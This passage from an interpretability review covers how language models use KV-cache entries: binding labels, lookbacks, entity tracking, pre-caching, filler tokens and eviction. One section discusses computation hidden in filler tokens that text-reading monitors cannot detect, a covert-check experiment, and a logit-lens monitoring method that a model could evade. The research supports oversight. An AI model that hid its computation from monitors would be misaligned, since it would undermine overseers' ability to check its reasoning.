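They tested this on LLaMA 30B by estimating the difference between label 0 and label 1, averaged over many contexts, and using it to swap the two countries' labels while leaving the rest of the stored context unchanged. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 0 and 3%, as expected if the model now gives Alice the capital of Bob's country and Bob the capital of Alice's. Swapping the names' labels as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

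*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, found that labels based on order work well for pairs near the beginning or end of a context but become unreliable in the middle. There the models also rely on a lexical mechanism, which finds an entity through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly at the entity. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task that the model solved without binding identifiers.

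### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a model uses such labels to retrieve an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B then works roughly as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for each character and object carry a label for their order of mention, so Carla and the cup are both "second".
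2. By layers 33 to 38, attention has copied these labels to the position of "coffee", where they serve as an address. The same position holds a payload, the label that marks coffee as the second drink.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token, where they serve as a pointer.
4. The pointer enters the query and the address enters the key. They match, so attention brings the payload, "second drink", to the last token.
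5. Between layers 52 and 56, that payload becomes the pointer in another lookup, which retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. Unlike an induction head, a lookback needs two copies of a reference, one where the information is stored and one where the model later needs that information.

Their clearest test distinguishes a pointer to the answer from the answer word itself. They took a story in which the right answer, tea, was the first drink mentioned, and copied the vector at its last token into the model's run on the original story, in which the right answer, coffee, was the second. When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the vector therefore encoded the answer's place in the order but not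 yet the word. The experiment used 80 story pairs that the model could already answer.

### Swaps resolved at the question

These stories involve no changes to what a container holds. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, added one. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction swaps the contents of R and S. If the model rewrote the whole situation at the swap, it would bind R to the sock there. Alternatively, it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap to the label when the question comes. With labels 0, 1 and 2 for the three pairs, the swap is then the mapping

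$$\rho(0)=1,\quad \rho(1)=0,\quad \rho(2)=2.$$

To answer a question about R, the model starts from label 0, uses the mapping to turn it into 1, and retrieves the item with label 1, the sock.

In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the two boxes passed through the swap instruction. Oh and Demberg replaced the attention weights of one group of heads at the last token with weights from a donor prompt that required the model to read from a different place. This raised the score of the item at that place in the original prompt by 6.79. When the donor prompt differed only in its items, the score of the donor's item rose by 0.26, so these heads mainly determine where the model reads.

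Part of their case is less convincing. They patched the full stop after the swap and the colon just before the answer, and the colon had the larger effect. But the model forms its answer at the colon, so patching the upper layers there would transfer the answer under either account. Patching one full stop would also miss any state the model had stored on other words in the instruction. The stronger evidence is that patching the full stop affected mainly the box in question, since a complete updated state should have changed the answers for all three boxes.

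The stored keys matter more in some models than in others. Oh and Demberg shifted the label in the query, in the keys of the earlier text, or in both. In Gemma-2-9B, either shift alone redirected attention and the two together cancelled out, as expected from a matching process. In the Llama models, shifting the keys had most of the effect and shifting the query had little. In Gemma-3-12B, every effect was weak.

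The result is similar with several operations. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last token before the answer. Probes for the contents of the box being asked about reached nearly 90% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%. Probes for the location of every item stayed below 30%, against about 12%. The box's contents after earlier operations did not become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, so the model seems to combine the relevant operations instead of applying them in order. Most of this evidence comes from linear probes on the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out a record in the cache that such probes can't read.

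Tang and colleagues also found that the model marks a removed item at the item's own word. Erasing that mark brought the item back into the answer, but erasing the mark at the box number did not, although a probe could read it there too. The model therefore seems to treat a removed item as gone from every box, not just one. This predicts specific mistakes that users can observe, and the table shows how often the model wrongly left the item out.

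| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 holds another pill, then ask about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, put it in Box 0, then ask about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark corrected 59 to 74% of the mistakes in the first two rows, but only 24% of CodeLlama's mistakes in the last row, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

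### A frozen writer and a trained reader

These experiments show which information models use when they answer, but the cache entries for an operation might hold more. In September 2026, Wu and Shomali separated what the cache holds from what the model uses by splitting the model into a writer and a reader. The writer is the unmodified model, which processes the descriptions and the operation and stores its keys and values in the cache. The reader is the same model at the question and answer positions, with a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights) switched on only there. They recomputed the cache at every training step with the adapter off, so training could change how the reader used the cache but not what the cache held.

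They gave the reader three views of that cache:

- open, in which it can attend to everything;
- operation only, in which it can attend to the line that states the operation but to none of the descriptions;
- blocked, in which it can attend to neither, which measures guessing.

An operation line such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B" doesn't mention any item, so a reader that gives the right item from that line alone must be using what the writer stored there. Wu and Shomali trained some readers in the operation-only view, which they call isolation training, and others on the same examples with everything visible. The table gives accuracy in the operation-only view, over both questions and three training runs.

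| Model | Untrained | Trained with everything visible | Isolation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.25 | 0.78 to 1.00 |

The untrained model responds to the stored information. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the operation line's entries with those from a prompt with other items moved the score towards the other prompt's answer in all 32 test sets, but changed the answer in only one.

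Another test used a later comment line, "state saved after the swap", whose entries could draw on more of the text than the swap line's. Readers given only the comment scored about 0.055, no better than guessing. These readers had apparently been trained on the swap line, so a reader trained on the comment might do better.

### What the operation line holds

A swap both reads and changes each box it names. To separate reading from changing, Wu and Shomali switched to short programs. Four lines assign numbers to four variables, one line performs an operation such as `a = b + 1`, and the model has to print a variable. This operation reads b, writes a and leaves c and d alone. If the entries hold only the variables that the operation reads or writes, training should make a and b recoverable but not c and d.

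In Llama-3.1-8B, the reader did better than guessing on a and b, but not on the two variables that weren't in the operation. During isolation training, its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer, fell from 2.43 to 1.34 for a and from 2.37 to 0.99 for b. For the other two variables, the loss ended at about 2.80, close to the 2.77 expected from guessing among the 16 possible values. Transplanting the operation line from a program with other values gave the same pattern. The share of answers that matched the donor program exceeded the share that matched the recipient by 0.50 for a and 0.65 for b, and by 0.00 for a variable that wasn't in the operation. A second reader and two readers for Mistral-7B gave similar results, though the effects in Mistral were smaller.

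Wu and Shomali report in the appendix that the measure they had fixed beforehand showed no effect (+0.01), because it included a variable that was bound to show no difference. They chose the comparison between mentioned and unmentioned variables afterwards. They also excluded one of the three readers for each model because it failed an accuracy check with everything visible.

### How a transplant redirects the model

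The untrained model uses the operation line differently. Suppose a program sets a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11 and then runs `a = b + 1`, so the answer is 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the cache entries for the operation line with those from a program with the same four numbers but the operation `a = c + 1`, leaving the visible text unchanged. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B then answered c + 1, here 21, in 64.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% without the transplant. When they also masked the line that sets c, the share fell to zero.

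So the transplanted entries made the model take the number from a different visible line. Since both programs contained the same numbers, the transplant couldn't have worked by importing a new one. Mistral-7B behaved similarly, and isolation training did not weaken the effect in Llama.

Training also makes the models take the answer from the donor's operation line more often. When all four assignments were masked, the donor's value could only have come from that line. The trained Llama readers gave the donor's answer in 47 to 51% of cases, compared with 12% for the untrained model. In Mistral-7B, training raised the rate from 19% to about 30 to 33%.

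This value seems to be stored in one place. In Llama-3.1-8B, transplanting only the entry for the operand name, the "b" in `a = b + 1`, worked as well as transplanting the whole line. Of the 32 layers, 12 to 15 contributed most, and 8 to 11 contributed less. In Mistral-7B the main site was layers 14 to 17. The untrained model uses the same site to determine where to read. Overwriting the operand's entry in layers 12 to 15 lowered Llama's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.24 with all the text visible. In about half the test sets, the model then answered with a's old value plus one, as if the line were `a = a + 1`.

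After a transplant at this site, a trained reader asked for b returned the donor's value of b. The entry therefore contains the number that the operation read, and the reader adds one when asked for a, so the result of the operation need not be stored.

Wu and Shomali's *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* reports that the model writes the operand's value into the entry as a record while processing the operation. When answering, the unmodified model uses the entry mainly as an address in a lookback, to find the line that gives the value. Masking that line reduced the model's accuracy from 0.933 to zero, although the entry still held the number.

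The paper also says that the entry "addresses by value, not by name", which describes the trained readers better than the untrained model. In the untrained Llama, changing only the operand's name in the donor redirected 41% of answers, compared with 32% for changing only its position and 13% for changing only its value.

### Lookup or new computation

An adapter with millions of weights could learn either to retrieve the stored number or to calculate it from traces the model never uses in that way. Wu and Shomali say their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. They did not vary the adapter's size or train a control of equal capacity. Training only the parts that affect queries and keys was enough, and so was training only the parts that affect values and outputs.

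The readers trained on the numbers 10 to 25 nearly always failed on 30 to 45, with accuracies of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.17. When the answer stayed in the old range and only the surrounding numbers changed, two of these readers scored 0.71 and 0.86. A general lookup would return any number it found, so these readers had probably learned something closer to a table of 16 possible answers. Training on 10 to 99 raised accuracy on 30 to 45 to about 0.4 but did not improve it on 200 to 299. A reader trained on three box operations also answered "nothing" to all 256 questions about a fourth.

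Other evidence suggests that the readers retrieved something already in the cache. They relied on the same token and layers as the untrained model's own routing, and they could only guess when the donor's numbers all came from outside the program. Whether they retrieved the answer or worked it out, the information was in the cache, because the operation line never includes the number and training could not alter the entries. It is still unclear how much work it takes to turn the record into an answer. Isolation training lowered the readers' accuracy on new programs by between 0.02 and 0.17 when everything was visible.

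The method also worked on less artificial material. ToMi is a set of short stories in which characters move objects. When readers could see only the line that describes a move, isolation training raised accuracy from 0.04 to at least 0.97 on questions about where the object had started. On GSM8K, with the question and the last line of the solution hidden, accuracy after isolation training was only 0.21 to 0.23, compared with 0.02 for the untrained model.

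### Answers formed early and answers formed late

Li's results seem to show the opposite of Wu and Shomali's. In Li's experiments, the model used a conclusion in later entries instead of an updated field, while Wu and Shomali's untrained model used the original line instead of a stored value. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Mistral-7B.

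The order of the prompt might explain why a model works out some answers early and others only at question time. In Li's prompt about account roles, the rule comes straight after the role and well before the customer's request. From the rule onwards, the model can work out whether it must escalate, whatever order number the customer later gives. In the boxes task, the question comes last. Until then, any box could matter, so having every answer ready would mean storing the contents of all of them. Waiting for the question takes less work.

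Wu and Shomali's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fits this explanation. The question comes before the answer choices, so the model can judge each choice as it reads it. With the question hidden from the reader, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.599, compared with 0.638 when it could see everything. When the writer had never processed the question, the model scored 0.346. So the entries for the choices held much of what the model needed, and it could use them without training. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models tended to compute only what their goal required.

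Neither Li nor Wu and Shomali tested whether the order of the prompt makes the difference, and other explanations are possible. Li's decisions have two main outcomes, while a box can hold any of many items. Cai and Cai found that Qwen3-8B could recover a stored choice between two states but not among four. Li also kept every entry after the field, whereas Wu and Shomali left only one line visible. Part of Li's conclusion may also have formed late, in the closing instructions.

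A direct test would add one sentence to the boxes prompt, before the descriptions, announcing which box the question will be about. Because of the causal mask, this sentence's entries can't contain any items. The experimenter would then hide the descriptions, as Wu and Shomali did, and ask the untrained model about the announced box. In the control, the sentence would name a box that the swap doesn't touch, and the final question would stay the same. If models form answers early when the prompt indicates which answer will be needed, accuracy should rise well above 0.06 when the sentence announces the correct box and stay low in the control. If accuracy stays low in both, the number of possible answers or the number of surviving entries becomes the more likely explanation.

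The same idea can be tested on Li's prompts by including two rules that lead to opposite actions and not saying which one applies until the last line, after the field's entries have changed. The updated field should then influence the decision more than it did in Li's tests. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stored a verdict under each rule.

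## Computation stored for tokens not yet written

In Wu and Shomali's programs, the models stored an operand's number in the cache but made little direct use of it when they answered. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a cache entry should contain anything that isn't useful at its own position. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if that takes capacity away from the current prediction. With breadcrumbs, the model computes whatever helps the current prediction, and the results happen to be useful at later positions too.

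If a model recalled Paris at the word "France" in the prompt "The capital of France is", that would be pre-caching, because Paris doesn't help predict the next word, "is". Recognizing that a noun phrase has just ended does help predict "is", and a later token may reuse that information. A probe can't distinguish the two cases, because both leave readable information in the cache entry for "France".

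### Training a model that cannot prepare

Wu and colleagues separated them by changing how a model learns. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total prediction error over all positions. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights at work at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$, the adjustment follows the sum

$$\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction, while the terms with $j>i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction. Only the $j>i$ terms can train the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues removed them in what they called myopic training. Later tokens could still attend to earlier ones, and the losses at later tokens still trained the matrices that turn a residual vector into a key and a value, but those losses no longer influenced the computation that produced the residual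 vector.

An experiment on a made-up task showed that transformers can learn to pre-cache. The model reads a series of random numbers. At some positions it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and at the rest it repeats the current number. A two-layer model can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute each sine as the number arrives and add them up later. Ordinary training reached an error of 0.10 or less, while myopic training stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, the error of a model that always outputs zero. Ordinary training succeeded even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so any given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed.

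On real text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and measured the average surprise per token (lower is better).

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Keys and values of earlier tokens set to zero | 5.33 |

Access to earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that benefit. To measure what the ordinary model gave up at the current token, another model was trained to predict only the next token, using past states from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this scale, breadcrumbs explain most of what later tokens gain from the cache.

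The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from weights that had already undergone ordinary training, and all the training texts were 64 tokens long, which leaves few later tokens that could benefit from preparation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Most of the later evidence comes from interventions on trained models.

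### A rhyme prepared at the line break

To write a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a suitable word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers with more interpretable features. In one published example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

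Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" made it write a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

The end word comes several tokens after the line break, so the change must have reached it through the cache. Later tokens may have read the planned word from the line break's entries. But the model also predicts the first word of the new line at the line break, so the change may instead have altered the first few words, which then led to a different ending. Copying only the line break's entries while keeping the first words fixed would distinguish these explanations.

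Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same effect in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from the residual vector at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, probes at the line break did much better than probes at later positions in the largest model of each family.

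In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme made 63% of the lines end in the other rhyme at layer 33, where the effect was strongest. The rate varied from 40% to 90% across only five pairs of prompts. Replacing the vector at the last word of the first line worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, so the information had moved from the rhyme word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could decode information about the rhyme at the line break, but replacing the vector there had almost no effect at any layer, and the models kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

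Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma-3-27B carried most of the transfer. At the line break, three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word. They appear to copy the sound that the next line has to match. Ma and Rui counted any line with the donor's rhyme as a success, so their result doesn't show that Gemma had chosen a particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently had.

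The rhyme also does not settle the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it picks words in the second line that lead to that rhyme. If the model plans backward, a planned "rabbit" helps to predict the first words of the second line, so it is useful at the line break as well as at the rhyme.

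### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, give a cleaner case. They are the same for every question, and predicting the next dot takes almost no computation, so any information about the question in a dot's cache entries is of little use for that prediction.

In a simple test of this, Wu and colleagues trained small models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. The longer padding improved the ordinary model and harmed the myopic one. They conclude that the ordinary model had learned to compute at the zeros, and suggest that the longer input made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits.

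Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models that had not been specially trained to use filler, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Here is their accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition (the age at which Mozart died plus 93) | 54% to 72% | not reported |
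| Two-fact addition (two atomic numbers) | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| A letter in the name of a city or element | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| System of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations. Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped about 10 points less on one-fact addition. Filler before the question didn't help. This is expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later tokens.

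Filler tokens let the model do more in parallel, such as looking up two facts at different positions, but they don't let it take more steps in sequence. A later token reads an entry from layer 40 at its own layer 40, so a chain of steps still has to fit into one pass up the layers, however many filler tokens there are. Written reasoning allows more steps in sequence because each new token starts again at layer 1 with the previous result available as text.

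### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the position that produces the answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3 to 4%, and the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions directed 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late filler positions attended to earlier ones. Information can therefore pass from the question to the filler and from there to the answer.

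In two-fact addition, the logit lens showed the first atomic number most clearly at the first few filler dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the failure came at the addition.

Solving the equations requires no factual recall. One prompt sets a variable to 50, defines a second variable as twice the first minus 21, and asks for twice the second minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129. Without filler, these values appeared in order in successively later layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation therefore resembles a single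 ordinary pass spread over more positions, although this comparison rests on averaged plots for one task.

These results favour pre-caching, since the atomic number of tungsten does not help predict a dot. But answers often follow questions directly in ordinary text, so training may have taught the model to start computing the answer as soon as a question ends, because this usually helps predict the next token. That could explain the computation at the first few dots, but the later dots are harder to explain this way.

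### Gains that need no stored computation

Better accuracy with filler doesn't by itself show that the filler entries hold anything about the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B didn't improve on either task. With ten worked examples in the prompt, using animal names as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero, because the model stopped giving short answers.

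In one experiment on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text. Without worked examples, counting filler had raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% with the block. The blocked filler's cache entries couldn't contain anything about the numbers to multiply, so the gain must have come from something else. They suggest that filler redistributes attention or changes the positions of the tokens.

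On another task, counting the variables in a piece of code, animal names as filler helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers. Baherwani and colleagues ran the model with Fibonacci filler and replaced the residual vectors at all filler positions with those from a run with animal names. Replacing them at any layer up to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, and recovery fell to zero by layer 70. They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but recovery there has to be high, because replacing the vectors at the bottom of the stack nearly turns the run into one with animal names. The decline is more informative because a replacement at layer 30 leaves the filler's cache entries below that layer unchanged, while one at layer 70 changes only the entries above it. The model therefore seems to read what it needs from the filler between those layers.

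### Transplanting only the filler entries

Copying cache entries between runs shows whether the answer depends on what the filler tokens' entries contain. Brauer and colleagues paired one-fact questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied only the cache entries of 100 filler dots from one question's run to the other's. Both runs have the same dots in the same positions, so these entries can differ only because of the earlier text.

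The donor's answer ranked 96th on average among the recipient's candidates for the next token before the transplant, and 11th after it. The recipient then gave the donor's answer in 13% of the 500 pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where the donor had been right and the recipient wrong.

A token's rank is the number of higher-scoring tokens plus one, so at rank 11 ten tokens still score higher than the donor's answer. For example, its probability might have risen from 0.05% to 0.5% while the recipient's own answer stayed at 60%. If the answer depended on the filler alone, the recipient would give the donor's output. DeepSeek V3 gets about 72% of these questions right with 100 dots, so the donor's correct answer should appear in about 70% of pairs or more. If the answer didn't depend on the filler at all, the donor's answer would have stayed near rank 96. The model therefore relies on the filler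 in part, and it can still read the recipient's question directly and look up the fact again.

The method may also understate how much the answer relies on the filler entries. Brauer and colleagues describe splicing the donor's filler entries into the recipient's finished cache and then decoding the next token. The few tokens between the filler and the answer, such as "Answer:", would then keep entries that the model computed from the recipient's own filler. Li's experiments on rules and fields showed that such later entries can strongly preserve a decision.

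The equations gave a similar result. In 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the recipient's answer in 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Most of the changed answers therefore did not match the donor's, so part of the effect is damage. General disturbance could also raise the rank of many numbers at once. Measuring the rank of a third number, unrelated to either run, would show how much of the shift is specific to the donor.

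Brauer and colleagues tested this more directly in a further experiment on two-fact addition with 50 dots. They used 405 pairs that shared the second element and differed in the first, and copied only some of the 53 filler positions at a time.

| Filler entries copied | Positions | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Where the logit lens often shows the first number | 12 | 65 | 4.4% |
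| All the others | 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

Twelve positions produced 93% of the shift for the first number, and 16 produced 85% for the second. The model therefore gets most of its information about each number from the positions where the logit lens finds that number.

### Reading computation that the text doesn't show

Filler text, such as a row of dots, looks the same whatever the model computes over it, so a monitor that reads only the text can't detect that computation. Developers check some models by reading their written reasoning, which has the same limitation. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its compliance on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the other problems, and the filler gave no sign of the extra check. The instruction was in the prompt, so the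 test shows that the model can make a check that its text doesn't reveal, not that it was hiding a goal of its own.

A monitor with access to the model's internal vectors can do better. Brauer and colleagues' method needs no training and no correct answers:

1. It applies the logit lens at every filler position, in the upper half of the layers.
2. It subtracts each token's average probability over many questions, which removes tokens that always score high.
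3. It adds up the scores over layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest tokens.
4. It gives the list to a second language model, which guesses what the first was working on without seeing the question.

For one addition, the list began with the Chinese word for boron and also contained "Neptune", "93" and "Np", which point to the elements boron and neptunium. The best judge model had the right intermediate values among its top two guesses in 82 to 94% of examples, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the right values were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind in 35 to 85% of examples. When the judge received the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't guessing from the type of task. It did rely on context, since its accuracy on DeepSeek V3's two-fact additions fell from 82% to 36% when only the numbers were left in the list.

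These rates cover only questions that the models answered correctly, and each task was chosen to have an intermediate value with a short name, such as a number, a city or an element. An intention to deceive has no single token that the logit lens could find, and a model under pressure to hide its computation might store it in a form that this method can't detect. Brauer and colleagues didn't test either case. The method also requires the model's internal vectors, which outsiders can get for open models but not for closed ones unless they have the same access as the developer.

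## Which entries matter over a long context

In Brauer and colleagues' transplants, 12 of 53 filler positions carried most of the information about one number. A long prompt has thousands of positions, and a given answer probably depends on few of them. Researchers look for those few by replacing or deleting entries, or by blocking attention to them. All three methods can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the information they remove.

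### Replacing the prompt above a chosen layer

Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, tested how far up the layers, and for how long, a model needs the entries of its prompt. The model processes the prompt and starts answering as usual. After a chosen number of generated tokens, the researchers overwrite the prompt's keys and values at a chosen layer and every layer above it, then let the model finish. They don't touch the entries of the tokens it has generated. The new entries are one of the following:

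- zeros;
- entries from a blank prompt, which keeps the chat template (the fixed markers around the user's message) but fills the message with the letter "a" to the same length;
- entries from a prompt for another task.

With an intact cache, Qwen3-4B solved 90% of 100 GSM8K problems. The researchers then overwrote the cache in the model's last layers before the answer began, using either zeros or the entries from a blank prompt. Overwriting the last three of the 36 layers made little difference in either case. When they overwrote the last six, the model still solved 88% with the blank prompt's entries, but only 48% with zeros. Overwriting the last nine did more damage. With zeros, the model solved 1%, and in the published examples it repeated one word endlessly. With the blank prompt's entries, it reached 87% if it had first written 25 tokens from the intact cache, while with zeros it needed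 about 170 to do as well.

Replacing the upper layers' cache entries with entries from other tasks shows what the lower layers supply. In one example, the prompt asked Qwen3-4B to sort points by their distance from the origin with merge sort. After 15 tokens, the researchers overwrote the entries in layer 12 and above.

| Task that supplied the entries | Code the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Merge sort of colours by brightness | Merge sort, comparing brightness |
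| Bubble sort of email addresses by domain | Bubble sort, comparing email domains |
| Gaps between prime numbers | A test for prime numbers |

The function kept its original name in all three cases, presumably because the model had already written it.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model uses the prompt's content in the lower layers but needs only its form in the upper layers. The blank prompt also did better than zeros in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, although the gap was smaller in Qwen3-8B.

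The model still had access to the task in the upper-layer finding, because the entries below layer 30 were intact. Each new token could read the problem there and carry what it needed up its own residual stream. New tokens seem to have mostly finished reading the prompt by layer 30. They had not quite finished at layer 27, where answers written with the blank prompt contained small errors of content. The model took 10% off a price instead of 30%, and changed the names of two people. In a coding problem it wrote a correct formula but called the function `a`, possibly copying the filler.

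The claim about form has weaker support. Zeroed positions still receive attention, and zeroing also destroys the attention sink at the first token. The blank prompt begins with the same template, so it supplies a normal sink. The gap between the two conditions may therefore reflect the harm from zeroing more than the value of the template. The experiment did not include a donor of ordinary text without a template, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of role markers, length and position.

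The timing results are also hard to interpret. The paper gives a median length of 147 tokens for this test, apparently the length of the answers. If so, the model had finished more than half of its answers by token 170, so the zeros could not have affected them. GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long, so these experiments don't show what a model reads from a long document.

### What eviction shows

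Methods that evict entries to save memory also give evidence about which entries hold useful information. H2O keeps the entries that have received the most attention so far, along with the most recent ones. SnapKV keeps the entries that receive the most attention from a window of recent tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the entries for the first few tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and for the most recent tokens, regardless of attention scores.

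If a model still answers correctly after cache entries are evicted, either those entries held nothing essential to the answer or other entries held the same information. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the eviction may have removed information the model needed or merely disrupted its computation.

An attention score alone doesn't determine how much a deletion matters. Molodtsov, Alimaskina and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Guided KV Cache Eviction in Block Diffusion Language Models*, give the exact change in a head's output when it loses one entry:

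$$\lVert o-o_{-i}\rVert=\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,\lVert v_i-o\rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the entry's attention weight, $v_i$ its value and $o$ the head's output. In the earlier example with two entries, A had a weight of 0.73 and the value (1, 0), and B had a weight of 0.27 and the value (0, 1). Deleting B changes the output from (0.73, 0.27) to (1, 0), a distance of 0.38. If B's value had also been (1, 0), deleting it would not have changed the output, whatever its weight, so even an entry with a high attention weight can be redundant.

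### Attention against recency

In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) compared eviction methods on reasoning tasks, with caches limited to 128 to 512 tokens. SnapKV originally compressed only the prompt, so they extended it to reselect entries every 128 generated tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for a model trained to reason at length and for an ordinary chat model.

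| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 128 tokens | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 512 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 128 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, extended | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| H2O | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

With a full cache, the reasoning model scored 0.70 and the chat model 0.88.

Keeping recent text was nearly useless for the reasoning model at 128 tokens, although the latest steps of its reasoning were still in the cache. The model evidently relied on older entries. Liu and colleagues found that the two attention-based methods kept more of the important words from the question, which fits this explanation. Keeping recent text worked for the chat model at 512 tokens, probably because the problem and a short solution nearly fit within that limit.

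In the chat model, SnapKV's accuracy stayed between 0.53 and 0.56 at every cache size, far below the accuracy with the full cache. If lost information were the reason, a cache four times as large should have helped. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, and on a harder set of maths problems the reasoning models averaged 1,600 to 1,700 tokens even with a full cache. Some of the differences in accuracy between methods may therefore reflect which method let the model finish within the limit.

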